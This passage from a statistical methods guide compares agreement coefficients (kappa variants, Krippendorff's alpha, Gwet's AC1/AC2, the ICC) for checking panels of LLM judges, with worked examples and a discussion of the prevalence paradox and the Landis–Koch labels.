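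An agreement threshold therefore becomes harder to meet as the models under evaluation become better and more alike. An unchanged panel of judges could pass with a mixture of old and new models and fail a year later with only the best ones. Within a single evaluation, kappa is also likely to be lowest on the dimensions where nearly every model does well. If almost all the answers are safe, for example, the panel may fail on safety and pass on use of evidence.

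When the differences between models are small compared with the judges' errors, a ranking needs many more outputs before its order means anything. A low kappa is a useful warning of this, but it is a poor measure of the size of the errors. The average gap between the judges is a better one.

### Which items the gate is about

Because kappa depends on the mix of items, an agreement gate has to specify the population of items as well as the coefficient and threshold. Hayes and Krippendorff say the units in a reliability test should be a random sample, or close to one, of the data whose reliability is in question. In *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn that nonrandom sampling can substantially bias estimated agreement.

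Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, adds that the sample must be large enough to represent the diversity of what is being studied. This is a good reason to include very bad answers if the models being evaluated sometimes produce them, and the sample should then contain them about as often as the models produce them. Answers that the evaluator wrote to test the judges belong to a different population. They are still useful, but their results should be reported separately, for example as "both judges gave a 1 to all ten planted answers". The same question applies to the adversarial items in *ValueBlindBench*, which a later section discusses.

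A very weak system can have the same effect as planted answers, and it is harder to notice because its outputs belong in the evaluation. If ten of the 110 outputs in the example came from a weak model, quadratic kappa would support the claim that this model is the worst, but it would provide almost no evidence about the order of the others. Evaluators can check for this by leaving out one system at a time and recomputing kappa. If kappa falls sharply without the weakest system, the panel's agreement does not support a ranking of the rest.

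Items that the judges set aside can inflate agreement too. *Inter-Coder Agreement* repeats an example from Krippendorff in which two coders sort 86 cases into categories 0, 1 and 2, where 0 means the coder did not know what to assign. Both coders put the same 80 cases in category 0. These shared 0s inflate alpha, though only six cases remain to test whether the coders can apply the meaningful categories. A panel that gives a special code to refusals or empty answers could pass an agreement threshold in the same way.

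A heavily used category makes kappa very low in the first table but makes alpha too high here. The effect depends on whether the judges agree on which items fall outside that category. In the first table, A and B disagree about every output that they don't both score 5. Here, coders who agree on which cases are unclassifiable get a higher alpha, even if they apply the other categories badly.

### Coefficients designed to avoid the effect

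Some remedies change how chance agreement is calculated. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa that Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993. It ignores how often the judges use each category and assumes that chance would spread the scores evenly. With two categories, chance agreement is always 0.5 and the coefficient is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.80 for A and B.

Applying the same idea to q levels gives a chance agreement of 1/q. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published the resulting S coefficient in 1954, and later writers, including Brennan and Prediger, reinvented it several times. For A and B, S is (0.90 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.875. Chance agreement is 0.20 because the rubric has five levels, even though the judges used only two of them. Hayes and Krippendorff reject S because categories that nobody uses inflate it.

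Kilem Gwet, a statistical consultant, takes a different approach. He argues that kappa is wrong to treat all the scores as if chance had produced them, since at most a small portion of real ratings come from guessing. His coefficient AC1 estimates that portion from the spread of the scores. If π_k is the share of all scores at level k, chance agreement on a scale of q levels is

p_e = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (q − 1)

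AC1's chance term is largest when the judges use all the levels equally often, and it approaches zero as the scores concentrate on one level, whereas kappa's chance agreement approaches 1. AC2 is the weighted version of AC1 for ordered scores. It replaces exact agreement with the average credit and multiplies AC1's chance term by the sum of all the weights in the q-by-q table, divided by q, the number of levels. With five levels, the multiplier is 3 for linear weights and 3.75 for quadratic weights.

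For A and B, π is 0.95 for a 5 and 0.05 for a 4, so the sum is 0.095. The chance agreement for AC1 is 0.095/4 = 0.024, which gives an AC1 of 0.90. AC2 is 0.97 with linear weights and 0.99 with quadratic weights.

These values look much more sensible for judges who match on 90% of outputs. They also hardly change when the evaluator adds the ten bad answers, and supporters of these coefficients want that stability. In *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, Quarfoot and Levine (2016) use simulations to compare coefficients under different mixes of items. They recommend AC2 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient because these vary less.

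But stability has a drawback. The middle column below gives the expected result for two judges who assign 5s and 4s at random in a 95-to-5 ratio, without looking at the items.

| Coefficient | A and B | Random 4s and 5s | A and B with ten bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted kappa | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic kappa | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| S, five levels | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
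| AC2, quadratic | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

AC1 and AC2 can't distinguish A and B from judges who are guessing because of what these coefficients count as chance. *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016), a defense of AC1 against Krippendorff, explains the reasoning for two categories. Raters who guess are assumed to choose each category half the time, so AC1's estimate of guessing rises as the scores become more evenly spread. A judge that gives a 5 by default doesn't choose evenly, and its scores have little spread, so AC1's estimate of its guessing is close to zero. This is a serious weakness for a gate, since LLM judges often give most outputs high scores.

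AC2 also depends on rubric levels that nobody uses. If the rubric had only levels 4 and 5, AC2 for A and B would be 0.89. Adding levels 1 to 3 raises it to 0.99 with quadratic weights, even though the scores stay the same.

The choice of coefficient matters much less when the scores are well spread. Gwet computed several coefficients for a small dataset of Krippendorff's, in which four observers sorted 12 units into five categories and used all five. Alpha was 0.743, AC1 was 0.775 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient was 0.773.

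### Krippendorff's reply

Krippendorff denies that there is a paradox. His 2013 reply uses the example of a test for a rare disease. Gwet (2013) quotes the reply at length in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* and then attacks it. In the example, two doctors give the test to the same 1,000 people. Each doctor finds one person with the disease, but they pick different people, so they agree on 998 results. Kappa and alpha are about zero. Krippendorff considers that correct because the doctors never agree that anyone is ill, and nobody should treat patients on the basis of such a test.

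This follows from his view of what a reliability coefficient is for. In his account of alpha, a value of zero means that observers are "unable to distinguish among units" or assign values at random. When nearly all units have the same value, observers have almost no opportunity to show that they can tell them apart.

Gwet answers that raters who strongly agree must receive a high agreement coefficient, and that whether a test can detect a rare condition is a separate question that needs a different study. He also considers the reverse case, in which the disease is very common, each doctor finds only one healthy person, and they again agree on 998 results. The coefficients are just as low, though the doctors have correctly identified 998 patients. Gwet takes this as proof that the low values have little to do with the quality of the test.

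The reversed example is less damaging than Gwet suggests. The doctors now disagree about who is healthy, so they still haven't shown that the test can separate the healthy from the ill. The agreement data don't support his description of the 998 diagnoses as correct, because two doctors who told almost everyone that they were ill would produce the same table.

Feng and Zhao's better argument is about task difficulty. Coders agree on a very easy task because almost all of them get it right, but on a very hard task they guess, and much of their agreement is luck. An estimate of chance agreement should therefore rise with difficulty. They report that AC1's estimate does rise, while alpha's falls. They also say that the low values persist in data that contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria, so a larger or more varied sample would not always remove the disagreement.

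Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) later ran a direct test, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. They found that AC1 came closest to the true value, while kappa and alpha underestimated it by about 31 percentage points. This is good evidence against using alpha to estimate how much of the raters' agreement is genuine. It doesn't settle the dispute, because they define reliability as agreement between raters with chance agreement removed, whereas Krippendorff wants to know whether the data can support the conclusions that someone will draw from them.

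Krippendorff's standard is the right one for a ranking. A ranking depends on differences between outputs, and A and B provide no evidence that they can recognize those differences, yet they would pass with an AC2 of 0.99. For a claim such as "at least 85% of these outputs deserve a 5", their 90% agreement is relevant and the kappa of −0.05 is misleading. But AC1 adds little here because, as Feng and Zhao acknowledge, it removes very little chance agreement from easy tasks. The evaluator might as well report percent agreement and the distribution of scores.

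A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the judges are bad. If A and B had both given a 4 to two of the ten outputs they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.29. A coefficient that changes this much because of two outputs in 100 is based on very little information. The gate should still fail, but whoever reports the result should explain that the sample couldn't show whether the judges can tell a 4 from a 5.

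### A case for AC2 in legal search

Some evaluators of LLM judges prefer AC2 because of the prevalence effect. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) studied which LLM could replace human graders and which coefficient should guide the choice. They work on legal research tools at Bloomberg, where they evaluate thousands of pairs of queries and documents each month. They concluded that alpha can mislead when scores are skewed, and that evaluators should use AC2 together with rank correlations.

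They tested six LLM judges against human grades for the relevance of search results, on a scale of 1 to 4, and computed seven coefficients for each judge. Here are three of the six:

| Judge | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Alpha | AC2, linear | AC2, quadratic | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
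| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The comparison supports their advice to use more than one coefficient. Llama 2 had the second-highest rank correlation of the six but matched the human grade only about a quarter of the time, so it ordered documents fairly well but used the scale differently from the human.

Pradhan and colleagues describe AC2's 0.78 as superior performance, but a higher value doesn't make a coefficient more accurate, and their results don't show that AC2 is better than alpha. GPT-4o came first on all seven coefficients, so they would have chosen the same judge with any of them. Alpha and quadratic AC2 also rank the same judges second and last. GPT-4o's alpha of 0.70 is well above its exact agreement and lies between the two versions of AC2, so there is no sign of the collapse that the prevalence effect produces.

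The skewed scores in the study come from a different experiment, in which GPT-4o compared two legal search systems on 117 queries. Scores on some dimensions, especially those for hallucinations, were extremely skewed and would have been a good test of AC2. Pradhan and colleagues used the skew to justify their choice of significance test but did not report agreement with human graders on those dimensions.

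Their case for AC2 under skew therefore rests on an argument in an appendix, and that argument contains an error. They say that AC2 stays stable because its denominator is proportional to 1 − Σp_k², where p_k is the share of scores at level k. But that quantity shrinks toward zero when one level dominates. It is the denominator of unweighted alpha in large samples, and it causes the problem they want to avoid. In Gwet's formula, it is part of chance agreement, which is subtracted from 1 to give the denominator. AC2 does stay high under skew, as they say, but that is because its formula puts chance agreement near zero.

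### Reporting agreement by group

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting agreement separately for each group, or stratum, of items. In the example with ten bad answers, quadratic kappa is 0.97 overall and −0.05 for the original outputs. It is undefined for the bad answers, because both judges gave all of them a 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. For those, the evaluator can report that the judges matched on all ten.

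Artstein recommends this kind of detail for annotation in general. Global coefficients can hide differences between types of data, between easy and hard items, and between annotators. He therefore advises researchers to use agreement studies to explore the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme. A gate needs a yes-or-no answer, but the evaluator can also publish the breakdown.

The evaluator should group outputs by something known before the judges start, such as the system that produced the output or the type of task. Grouping by the scores creates range restriction. If an evaluator selects only the outputs with an average score above 4, kappa for that group will usually be low even if the judges are good. Kappa is also unstable in small groups. In a group of 20 outputs, changing one score can change kappa a lot.

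It also helps to report agreement on each level, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested for yes-or-no ratings in the companion to their 1990 paper. For each level, the evaluator calculates the share of all scores at that level that the other judge matched. A and B gave 190 scores of 5 between them, and 180 of those, or 95%, had a match. They gave ten scores of 4, and none had a match. These two results explain why percent agreement is high and kappa is low, and show which claims the scores might support.

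The evaluator has to choose a coefficient before seeing the results. AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa when scores are skewed, so it is tempting to switch to it after a panel misses its kappa threshold. A later section describes a preregistered study that turned to AC1 after such a failure.

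## Fleiss kappa and the alternatives for three or more judges

The worked examples so far have had two judges. A panel of three has three pairs of judges, and a panel of five has ten, but an evaluator usually wants one number to compare with a threshold. A common choice is Fleiss kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It works for any number of raters, but it treats the levels of a rubric as unordered categories.

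### Fleiss kappa step by step

Suppose judges A, B and C score six outputs for accuracy:

| Output | A | B | C | Share of pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the share of the three pairs of judges that gave the output the same score. For output 1, A and B match but C matches neither, so the share is 1/3. In general, if n judges score an output and n_k of them choose level k, the share is

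P = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The observed agreement, p_o, is the average of these shares, which is 0.556.

For chance agreement, Fleiss kappa pools all 18 scores. The pool contains four 1s, three 2s, three 3s, three 4s and five 5s, so two scores drawn at random in those proportions match with probability

p_e = (4² + 3² + 3² + 3² + 5²) / 18² = 0.210

The usual formula then gives

κ = (0.556 − 0.210) / (1 − 0.210) = 0.44

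The 56% here is agreement between pairs of judges. As Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) explain in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, a study can also count an item as agreed when a majority of raters match, or only when all of them do. On these six outputs, the majority rule gives 100% and the unanimity rule 33%, so an evaluator who reports percent agreement for a panel has to say which of the three measures they used.

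Fleiss also defined a kappa for each category, which compares that category with all the others combined. It is 0.72 for level 5, 0.68 for level 1 and 0.20 for each of the levels between. The overall kappa is a weighted average of the five. The middle levels have lower kappas here because each has two neighboring levels that a judge can choose instead, while levels 1 and 5 have only one.

### What Fleiss kappa leaves out

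Suppose judge C gives output 1 a score of 1 instead of 4, while A and B still give it a 5. This disagreement is much more serious, but Fleiss kappa only falls from 0.44 to 0.43 because, like unweighted Cohen's kappa, it counts every mismatch equally. Even that small change comes from the pool, which now has one more 1 and one fewer 4. The average of the three pairs' quadratic kappas, by contrast, falls from 0.91 to 0.63.

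Fleiss kappa also can't show which judge is severe, because the formula uses only the number of judges who chose each level for each output. In the table, C scores four outputs lower than A and B do and never scores one higher, so C's average is 2.67 and theirs is 3.33. If the low score had instead come from C on outputs 1 and 5, from A on output 3 and from B on output 4, the counts would be the same and Fleiss kappa would still be 0.44. But the averages for A, B and C would be 3.17, 3.17 and 3.00, too close to single out C as strict.

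If C is consistently strict, the evaluator can adjust for it, but if the low scores come from different judges at random, there is no consistent bias to correct.

The two judges in the earlier example who are always one point apart have a Fleiss kappa of −0.28 but a quadratic kappa of 0.71.

### Changing raters and fixed panels

Fleiss kappa discards the raters' identities because they carried no information in the study that motivated the statistic. In that study, described in *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999), six psychiatrists diagnosed each of 30 patients, but not the same six each time. Fleiss's method assumed that each patient's six were drawn at random from a pool of 43. The "third psychiatrist" could be a different person from one patient to the next, so computing that rater's average or score distribution would have been meaningless. The five diagnostic categories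 also had no order.

Some LLM evaluations have this design, such as *ERRORQUAKE*, which drew two judges for each record from a pool of eight. But most panels are fixed, and the same three or so models score everything. Conger (1980) reworked the existing multi-rater kappas in *Integration and generalization of kappas for multiple raters*, and Davies and Fleiss (1982) published a version of kappa for a fixed set of raters. For a fixed panel, chance agreement can be calculated from each pair of judges' own score distributions, as in Cohen's kappa.

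On the six outputs, that change moves kappa only from 0.438 to 0.442. Vanbelle and colleagues give a real example in which three experts classified 33 fetal heart rate recordings as normal, suspicious or pathological. Unweighted kappa was 0.47 with pooled chance agreement and 0.48 with each expert's own distribution. With the experts' own distributions, linear weights raised kappa to 0.58 and quadratic weights raised it to 0.70. Ignoring the order of the categories therefore lowered kappa much more than using a coefficient designed for changing raters.

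Fleiss kappa is a good choice when the categories have no order. If judges label the main fault in an answer as "invented fact", "missing source" or "wrong format", no disagreement is larger than another. It also suits yes-or-no scores, where disagreements can only be one size. The prevalence effect still applies. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, asked people whether documents fully resolved a search query. Only 11.8% of the answers were yes, and Fleiss kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.846 on the same answers.

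### Averaging the pairs

The simplest alternative for an ordinal rubric is to compute weighted kappa for each pair of judges and take the mean. The same average computed with unweighted Cohen's kappas is now called Light's kappa. *Measures of response agreement for qualitative data* (Light, 1971) proposed measures of agreement among several observers who use unordered categories.

In the example, A and B agree perfectly, so their kappa is 1 under any weights. A and C have a linear kappa of 0.625 and a quadratic kappa of 0.864, and so do B and C. The mean over the three pairs is 0.75 with linear weights and 0.91 with quadratic weights.

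Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, used this average to check three people who graded JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. They say they averaged the pairs because weighted kappa does not extend to more than two raters. In fact it does, and the formulas in Vanbelle and colleagues cover any number. The multi-rater version averages the observed penalties over all pairs, averages the chance penalties over all pairs, and divides once at the end:

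κ_w = 1 − (mean observed penalty) / (mean chance penalty)

With quadratic weights, this gives 1 − 0.444/4.741 = 0.906 for the six outputs, compared with 0.909 for the mean of the pairs. The two are usually close. The main practical difference arises when two judges give every output a 5 on some dimension, because kappa for that pair is then undefined, and so is the mean of the pairs. The multi-rater version is still defined as long as the third judge's scores vary, and in this case it equals zero.

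Averaging agreement across judges can hide an outlier. Suppose judges A and B have a kappa of 0.85, but C has a kappa of only 0.30 with each of them. The mean is 0.48, the same as for a panel in which every pair has a kappa of 0.48. A threshold of 0.40 would pass both panels, even though C agrees only weakly with the other judges in the first.

Adding judges can make this harder to see. A fourth judge that behaves like A and B raises the mean to 0.58, and a fifth raises it to 0.63, even though C has not changed.

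The remedy is to publish every pairwise kappa alongside the mean and set a minimum for each pair, for example "a mean of at least 0.60 and no pair below 0.40". But a low pairwise kappa doesn't show which judge is wrong. Judges A and B may agree because they share a bias, and C may be the only one that scored correctly.

### Krippendorff's alpha with an ordinal distance

Alpha for unordered categories is almost the same as Fleiss kappa. Both pool the scores to estimate chance agreement, but alpha includes a small-sample correction. With 18 scores, alpha is 0.47 and Fleiss kappa is 0.44, but the difference is negligible with a few hundred scores.

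Unlike Fleiss kappa, alpha can account for the order of the scores if the evaluator chooses a suitable distance. The interval distance is the squared gap between two scores, so it assumes equal steps between adjacent scores, as quadratic weights do. For the judges who are always one point apart, alpha with this distance is 0.667 in a large sample.

The ordinal distance measures the steps differently. If n_c is the number of times level c appears in the pool, the distance between level c and a higher level k is

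d(c, k) = n_c/2 + (all scores at levels between c and k) + n_k/2

and the penalty is d². This is equivalent to lining up all the scores in the pool from lowest to highest, giving tied scores their average rank, and squaring the difference between ranks. The number attached to a level plays no part beyond fixing the order.

Krippendorff illustrates this with the four-observer dataset that Gwet used to compare coefficients. Among the scores that can be paired, levels 1 to 5 appear 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times, respectively. The ordinal distance is therefore 4.5 + 6.5 = 11 from 1 to 2 and 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 from 4 to 5. After squaring, a disagreement between 1 and 2 has a weight of 121, and one between 4 and 5 has a weight of 16. Alpha is 0.743 if the levels are treated as unordered, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 with the interval distance.

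The middle column below shows the original scores from judges A, B and C. In the last column, C has changed the score for output 1 from 4 to 1.

| Coefficient | C gives a 4 | C gives a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss kappa | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mean pairwise linear kappa | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Mean pairwise quadratic kappa | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Alpha, ordinal distance | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Alpha, interval distance | 0.91 | 0.60 |

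The ordinal distance doesn't assume that the steps of an ordinal rubric are equal. It assumes instead that a step is large when many scores lie around it, which can give odd results because LLM judges often give mostly 4s and 5s.

In the earlier example, two judges scored 100 good outputs and ten terrible ones, giving a pool of twenty 1s, ten 4s and 190 5s. The ordinal distance is 100 from 4 to 5 but only 15 from 1 to 4. Once these distances are squared, a disagreement between "good" and "excellent" would count 44 times as much as one between "terrible" and "good".

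Ordinal alpha does not let a few extreme scores dominate, which can be an advantage when ranking strong models. The ten terrible outputs raise interval alpha from −0.05 to 0.97 but ordinal alpha only to 0.68. The same property is a serious drawback for a safety rubric, because a judge who gives a 4 to an answer that deserves a 1 would receive almost no penalty. The ordinal distances also change with every new set of outputs, so the same pair of scores can count as a large disagreement in one evaluation and a small one in the next.

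Studies that report both coefficients show how much the order of the categories matters. Farinas and colleagues' raters scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 on correctness and on groundedness, meaning whether the university's policy documents supported the answer. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, four readers assessed tissue from 50 patients with breast cancer, and two of the measures, the estrogen and progesterone groups, each had five levels.

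| Ratings | Levels | Fleiss kappa | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, groundedness | 3 | 0.848 | 0.894 |
| Chatbot, correctness | 3 | 0.519 | 0.687 |
| Tissue, estrogen group | 5 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Tissue, progesterone group | 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

The gap between Fleiss kappa and alpha is larger for the chatbot's correctness scores than for its groundedness scores because the raters often split between 1 and 2 on correctness. On groundedness they were unanimous for 89.7% of the items, which left few near misses to receive partial credit. Mean pairwise linear kappa was 0.87 for groundedness and 0.60 for correctness, between Fleiss kappa and alpha in both cases. With a threshold of 0.60, the raters' agreement on correctness would fail with Fleiss kappa, pass with alpha, and exactly equal the threshold with linear kappa.

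Farinas and colleagues also ran a panel of three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B). For the one model whose answers people had also scored, alpha was 0.608 for groundedness and 0.711 for correctness among the LLM judges, and 0.661 and 0.643 among the people. With about 40 items, these differences are too small to show that either panel agrees more.

### The intraclass correlation

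The intraclass correlation (ICC) also works for larger panels. For a fixed panel, let V_o be the variance of the outputs' true averages, V_j the variance due to differences between the judges' averages, and V_e the remaining error variance. Vanbelle and colleagues give two versions:

ICC for agreement = V_o / (V_o + V_j + V_e)

ICC for consistency = V_o / (V_o + V_e)

The consistency version ignores differences in how strict the judges are, so it suits a ranking in which every judge scores every output. For A, B and C, the ICC is 0.92 for agreement and 0.97 for consistency. The difference comes from C's strictness. As with two judges, quadratic kappa for a fixed panel matches the agreement version in large samples.

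If the judges change from output to output, the evaluator cannot separate V_j from V_e and has to use a one-way ICC, which treats both as error. Each of these three versions can measure the reliability of either a single judge or the mean of all the judges, which makes six forms. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) gives guidelines for choosing among them.

The choice can decide the result by itself. *Krippendorff's Alpha*, a page of worked examples in the statistics language R, computes all six for one dataset with six subjects and four raters:

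| Version | Single rater | Mean of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.166 | 0.443 |
| Two-way, agreement | 0.290 | 0.620 |
| Two-way, consistency | 0.715 | 0.909 |

An evaluator could describe these ratings as almost worthless or as excellent and call the coefficient "the ICC" in both cases.

Like quadratic kappa, the ICC treats rubric scores as interval data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, describes this as usually defensible when a scale has at least five levels, roughly evenly spaced.

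For a fixed panel and a five-level rubric, mean pairwise weighted kappa is the best default. It uses the order of the levels, and readers can check the pairwise values for an outlier. Alpha is more practical when some scores are missing or the judges change. The ICC is most useful when the evaluator plans to publish the panel's average score, because it can estimate the reliability of that average directly.

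### One judge or the panel mean

Kappa and alpha measure how well individual judges agree, but evaluators usually rank models by the panel's average score. This average is more reliable than any one judge's score because errors in different directions partly cancel.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If a single judge's reliability is ρ, the mean of k such judges has reliability

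ρ_k = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.4 and three judges, the reliability of the average score is 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. At a single-judge reliability of 0.4, differences between outputs account for 40% of the variance in the scores and error for 60%. Averaging three judges cuts the error variance from 60 units to 20 and leaves the 40 units of real variance unchanged, so real differences account for 40 of the remaining 60 units, or 0.67.

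The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Shared errors don't cancel, and they also inflate ρ because they look the same in the data as real differences in quality. A later section covers how common shared errors are among LLM judges.

Schmidt and colleagues report both kinds of coefficient. They hired 46 people to grade documents by relevance to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 4, with at least three people per document. Alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, which they acknowledge is below the level that Krippendorff treats as reliable. The ICC for the panel means was 0.802, which is good by a widely used guideline. They base their analysis on the panel means.

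These two numbers reflect the same amount of disagreement, since putting 0.571 into the Spearman–Brown formula with three raters gives 0.80. The higher figure is legitimate for claims about the averages, but it isn't additional evidence that the graders agreed. Schmidt and colleagues also recomputed alpha with each grader left out in turn, and it stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single grader was responsible for the low value.

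If a gate tests the reliability of the panel mean, an evaluator can pass it by adding judges. Under the formula, six judges with a single-judge reliability of 0.4 reach 0.80, and so do sixteen judges with a reliability of 0.2. At 0.2, two judges with the same rubric give largely unrelated scores. The average of sixteen may still rank outputs well if the judges' errors are independent, but the rubric clearly doesn't determine what score each judge gives.

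The coefficient should match how the scores will be used. If the evaluator publishes only averages from this panel, the relevant figure is the reliability of the panel mean. A single-judge coefficient fits if other people will apply the rubric with one judge of their own, or if the claim concerns individual outputs that only one judge scored. A threshold set for single raters is much easier to pass with a panel mean, so evaluators should adjust it before applying it to one.

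### Repeated runs of one model

Three runs of the same model can look like three judges, because LLMs usually sample their answers at random and the scores can differ from run to run. Running one model three times is also cheaper and easier than finding three different models.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured how well LLM judges agree with themselves. Three open-weight models each judged the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. In SummaC, the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie. The table gives alpha across each model's three runs.

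| Model | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench items. Much stronger models have since replaced all three models. Self-agreement also varies widely between models and setups; for example, the small Qwen model that Norman and colleagues tested repeated its verdicts almost perfectly.

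Low self-agreement is a problem for a panel, because a judge that cannot reproduce its own scores is unlikely to match another judge's. Combining repeated runs of the same judge helps. On SummaC, a majority vote over three runs raised balanced accuracy against human labels from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Balanced accuracy weights consistent and inconsistent summaries equally.

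Turning off random sampling makes a model repeat itself exactly. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this hurts accuracy, but the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs. Their results show more clearly that perfect self-agreement didn't improve accuracy for any of the three models.

Repeated runs of one model are not extra judges, because they share everything except the random sampling. If a model scores long answers higher, it does so in every run. Averaging many runs gives a precise estimate of the model's typical score, but that score may still be a poor estimate of quality.

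Counting runs as judges also distorts the agreement coefficient. Suppose three models each score every output three times, and the evaluator treats the nine runs as nine judges and computes their mean pairwise kappa. Nine of the 36 pairs consist of two runs of the same model. If those pairs have a kappa of 0.9 and the pairs of different models have a kappa of 0.4, the mean is 0.525, and the panel passes a threshold of 0.50 that it should have failed. The evaluator should average each model's runs first and then compute agreement between the three models. Averaging will probably raise that agreement by removing sampling noise, and the higher figure correctly describes the published scores if they are also averages over runs.

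### Estimating each judge's severity

Instead of summarizing the panel in one coefficient, an evaluator can fit a statistical model that estimates how each judge uses the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a standard version for ordered scores. Each output has an unobserved quality q, and judge j has a set of cut points, τ_j2 to τ_j5 on a five-level rubric. The probability that the judge gives at least level k is

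P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q − τ_jk))

A judge that rarely gives a 5 has a high cut point for level 5. Fitting the model to all the scores gives an estimate of each output's quality, adjusted for how each judge uses the scale.

This is most useful when different judges score different outputs, but some outputs must have scores from several judges. Otherwise, the fit cannot separate a strict judge from a weak set of outputs.

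The approach needs more data than a kappa because it estimates four cut points for each judge on a five-level rubric. It also changes what a gate would test. The model removes differences in severity, so any agreement computed from its results ignores them, much as the consistency ICC does.

Some judges also differ in more than severity. Farinas and colleagues had three LLM judges score seven models and observed that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generous and Qwen3.5 harsh. Gemini gave every model a higher average than Qwen did. But GPT-5.4 differed from both mainly in using a narrower range of the scale. Its averages ran from 1.17 for the weakest model to 1.83 for the strongest, while Gemini's ran from 0.96 to 1.97 and Qwen's from 0.83 to 1.86. Correcting for severity by adding a constant to GPT-5.4's scores would not bring them into line with the other two, but separate cut points for each judge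 can capture this kind of difference.

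## Where the Landis–Koch labels come from and what they can decide

The labels that evaluators attach to kappa come from one short passage in a paper about something else. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, presented general methods for testing whether observers agree and whether one of them uses the categories differently from another. They wanted consistent words for the kappas in their worked example, so they named six ranges:

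| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| Below 0.00 | Poor |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. They gave no reason for placing the boundaries where they did.

### Two neurologists and 218 patients

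The example came from a 1953 study that compared multiple sclerosis in Winnipeg and New Orleans. A neurologist in each city examined the local patients and later sorted their records into four classes: certain, probable, possible (even odds), and doubtful or definitely not multiple sclerosis. Each neurologist then classified the other's patients from the records. That produced two diagnoses for each of 149 patients in Winnipeg and 69 in New Orleans. These are the Winnipeg patients:

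| New Orleans neurologist | Winnipeg: certain | Winnipeg: probable | Winnipeg: possible | Winnipeg: doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 38 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Probable | 33 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 47 |
| Possible | 10 | 14 | 5 | 6 | 35 |
| Doubtful | 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 37 | 11 | 17 | 149 |

The neurologists agreed on 64 patients, or 43%. Many of their disagreements were in the same direction, since the Winnipeg neurologist was certain about 84 patients and his colleague about only 44.

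Random pairing would produce matches for 28.0% of the patients, so unweighted kappa is (0.430 − 0.280)/(1 − 0.280) = 0.208. The average gap between the two diagnoses is 0.738 classes, against 1.190 by chance, which gives a linear kappa of 0.380. The average squared gap is 1.128, against 2.372 by chance, and quadratic kappa is therefore 0.525. The same calculations for both cities give:

| Weights | Winnipeg | Label | New Orleans | Label |
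|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.208 | Fair | 0.297 | Fair |
| Linear | 0.380 | Fair | 0.477 | Moderate |
| Quadratic | 0.525 | Moderate | 0.626 | Substantial |
| Neighboring classes count as a match | 0.596 | Moderate | 0.789 | Substantial |

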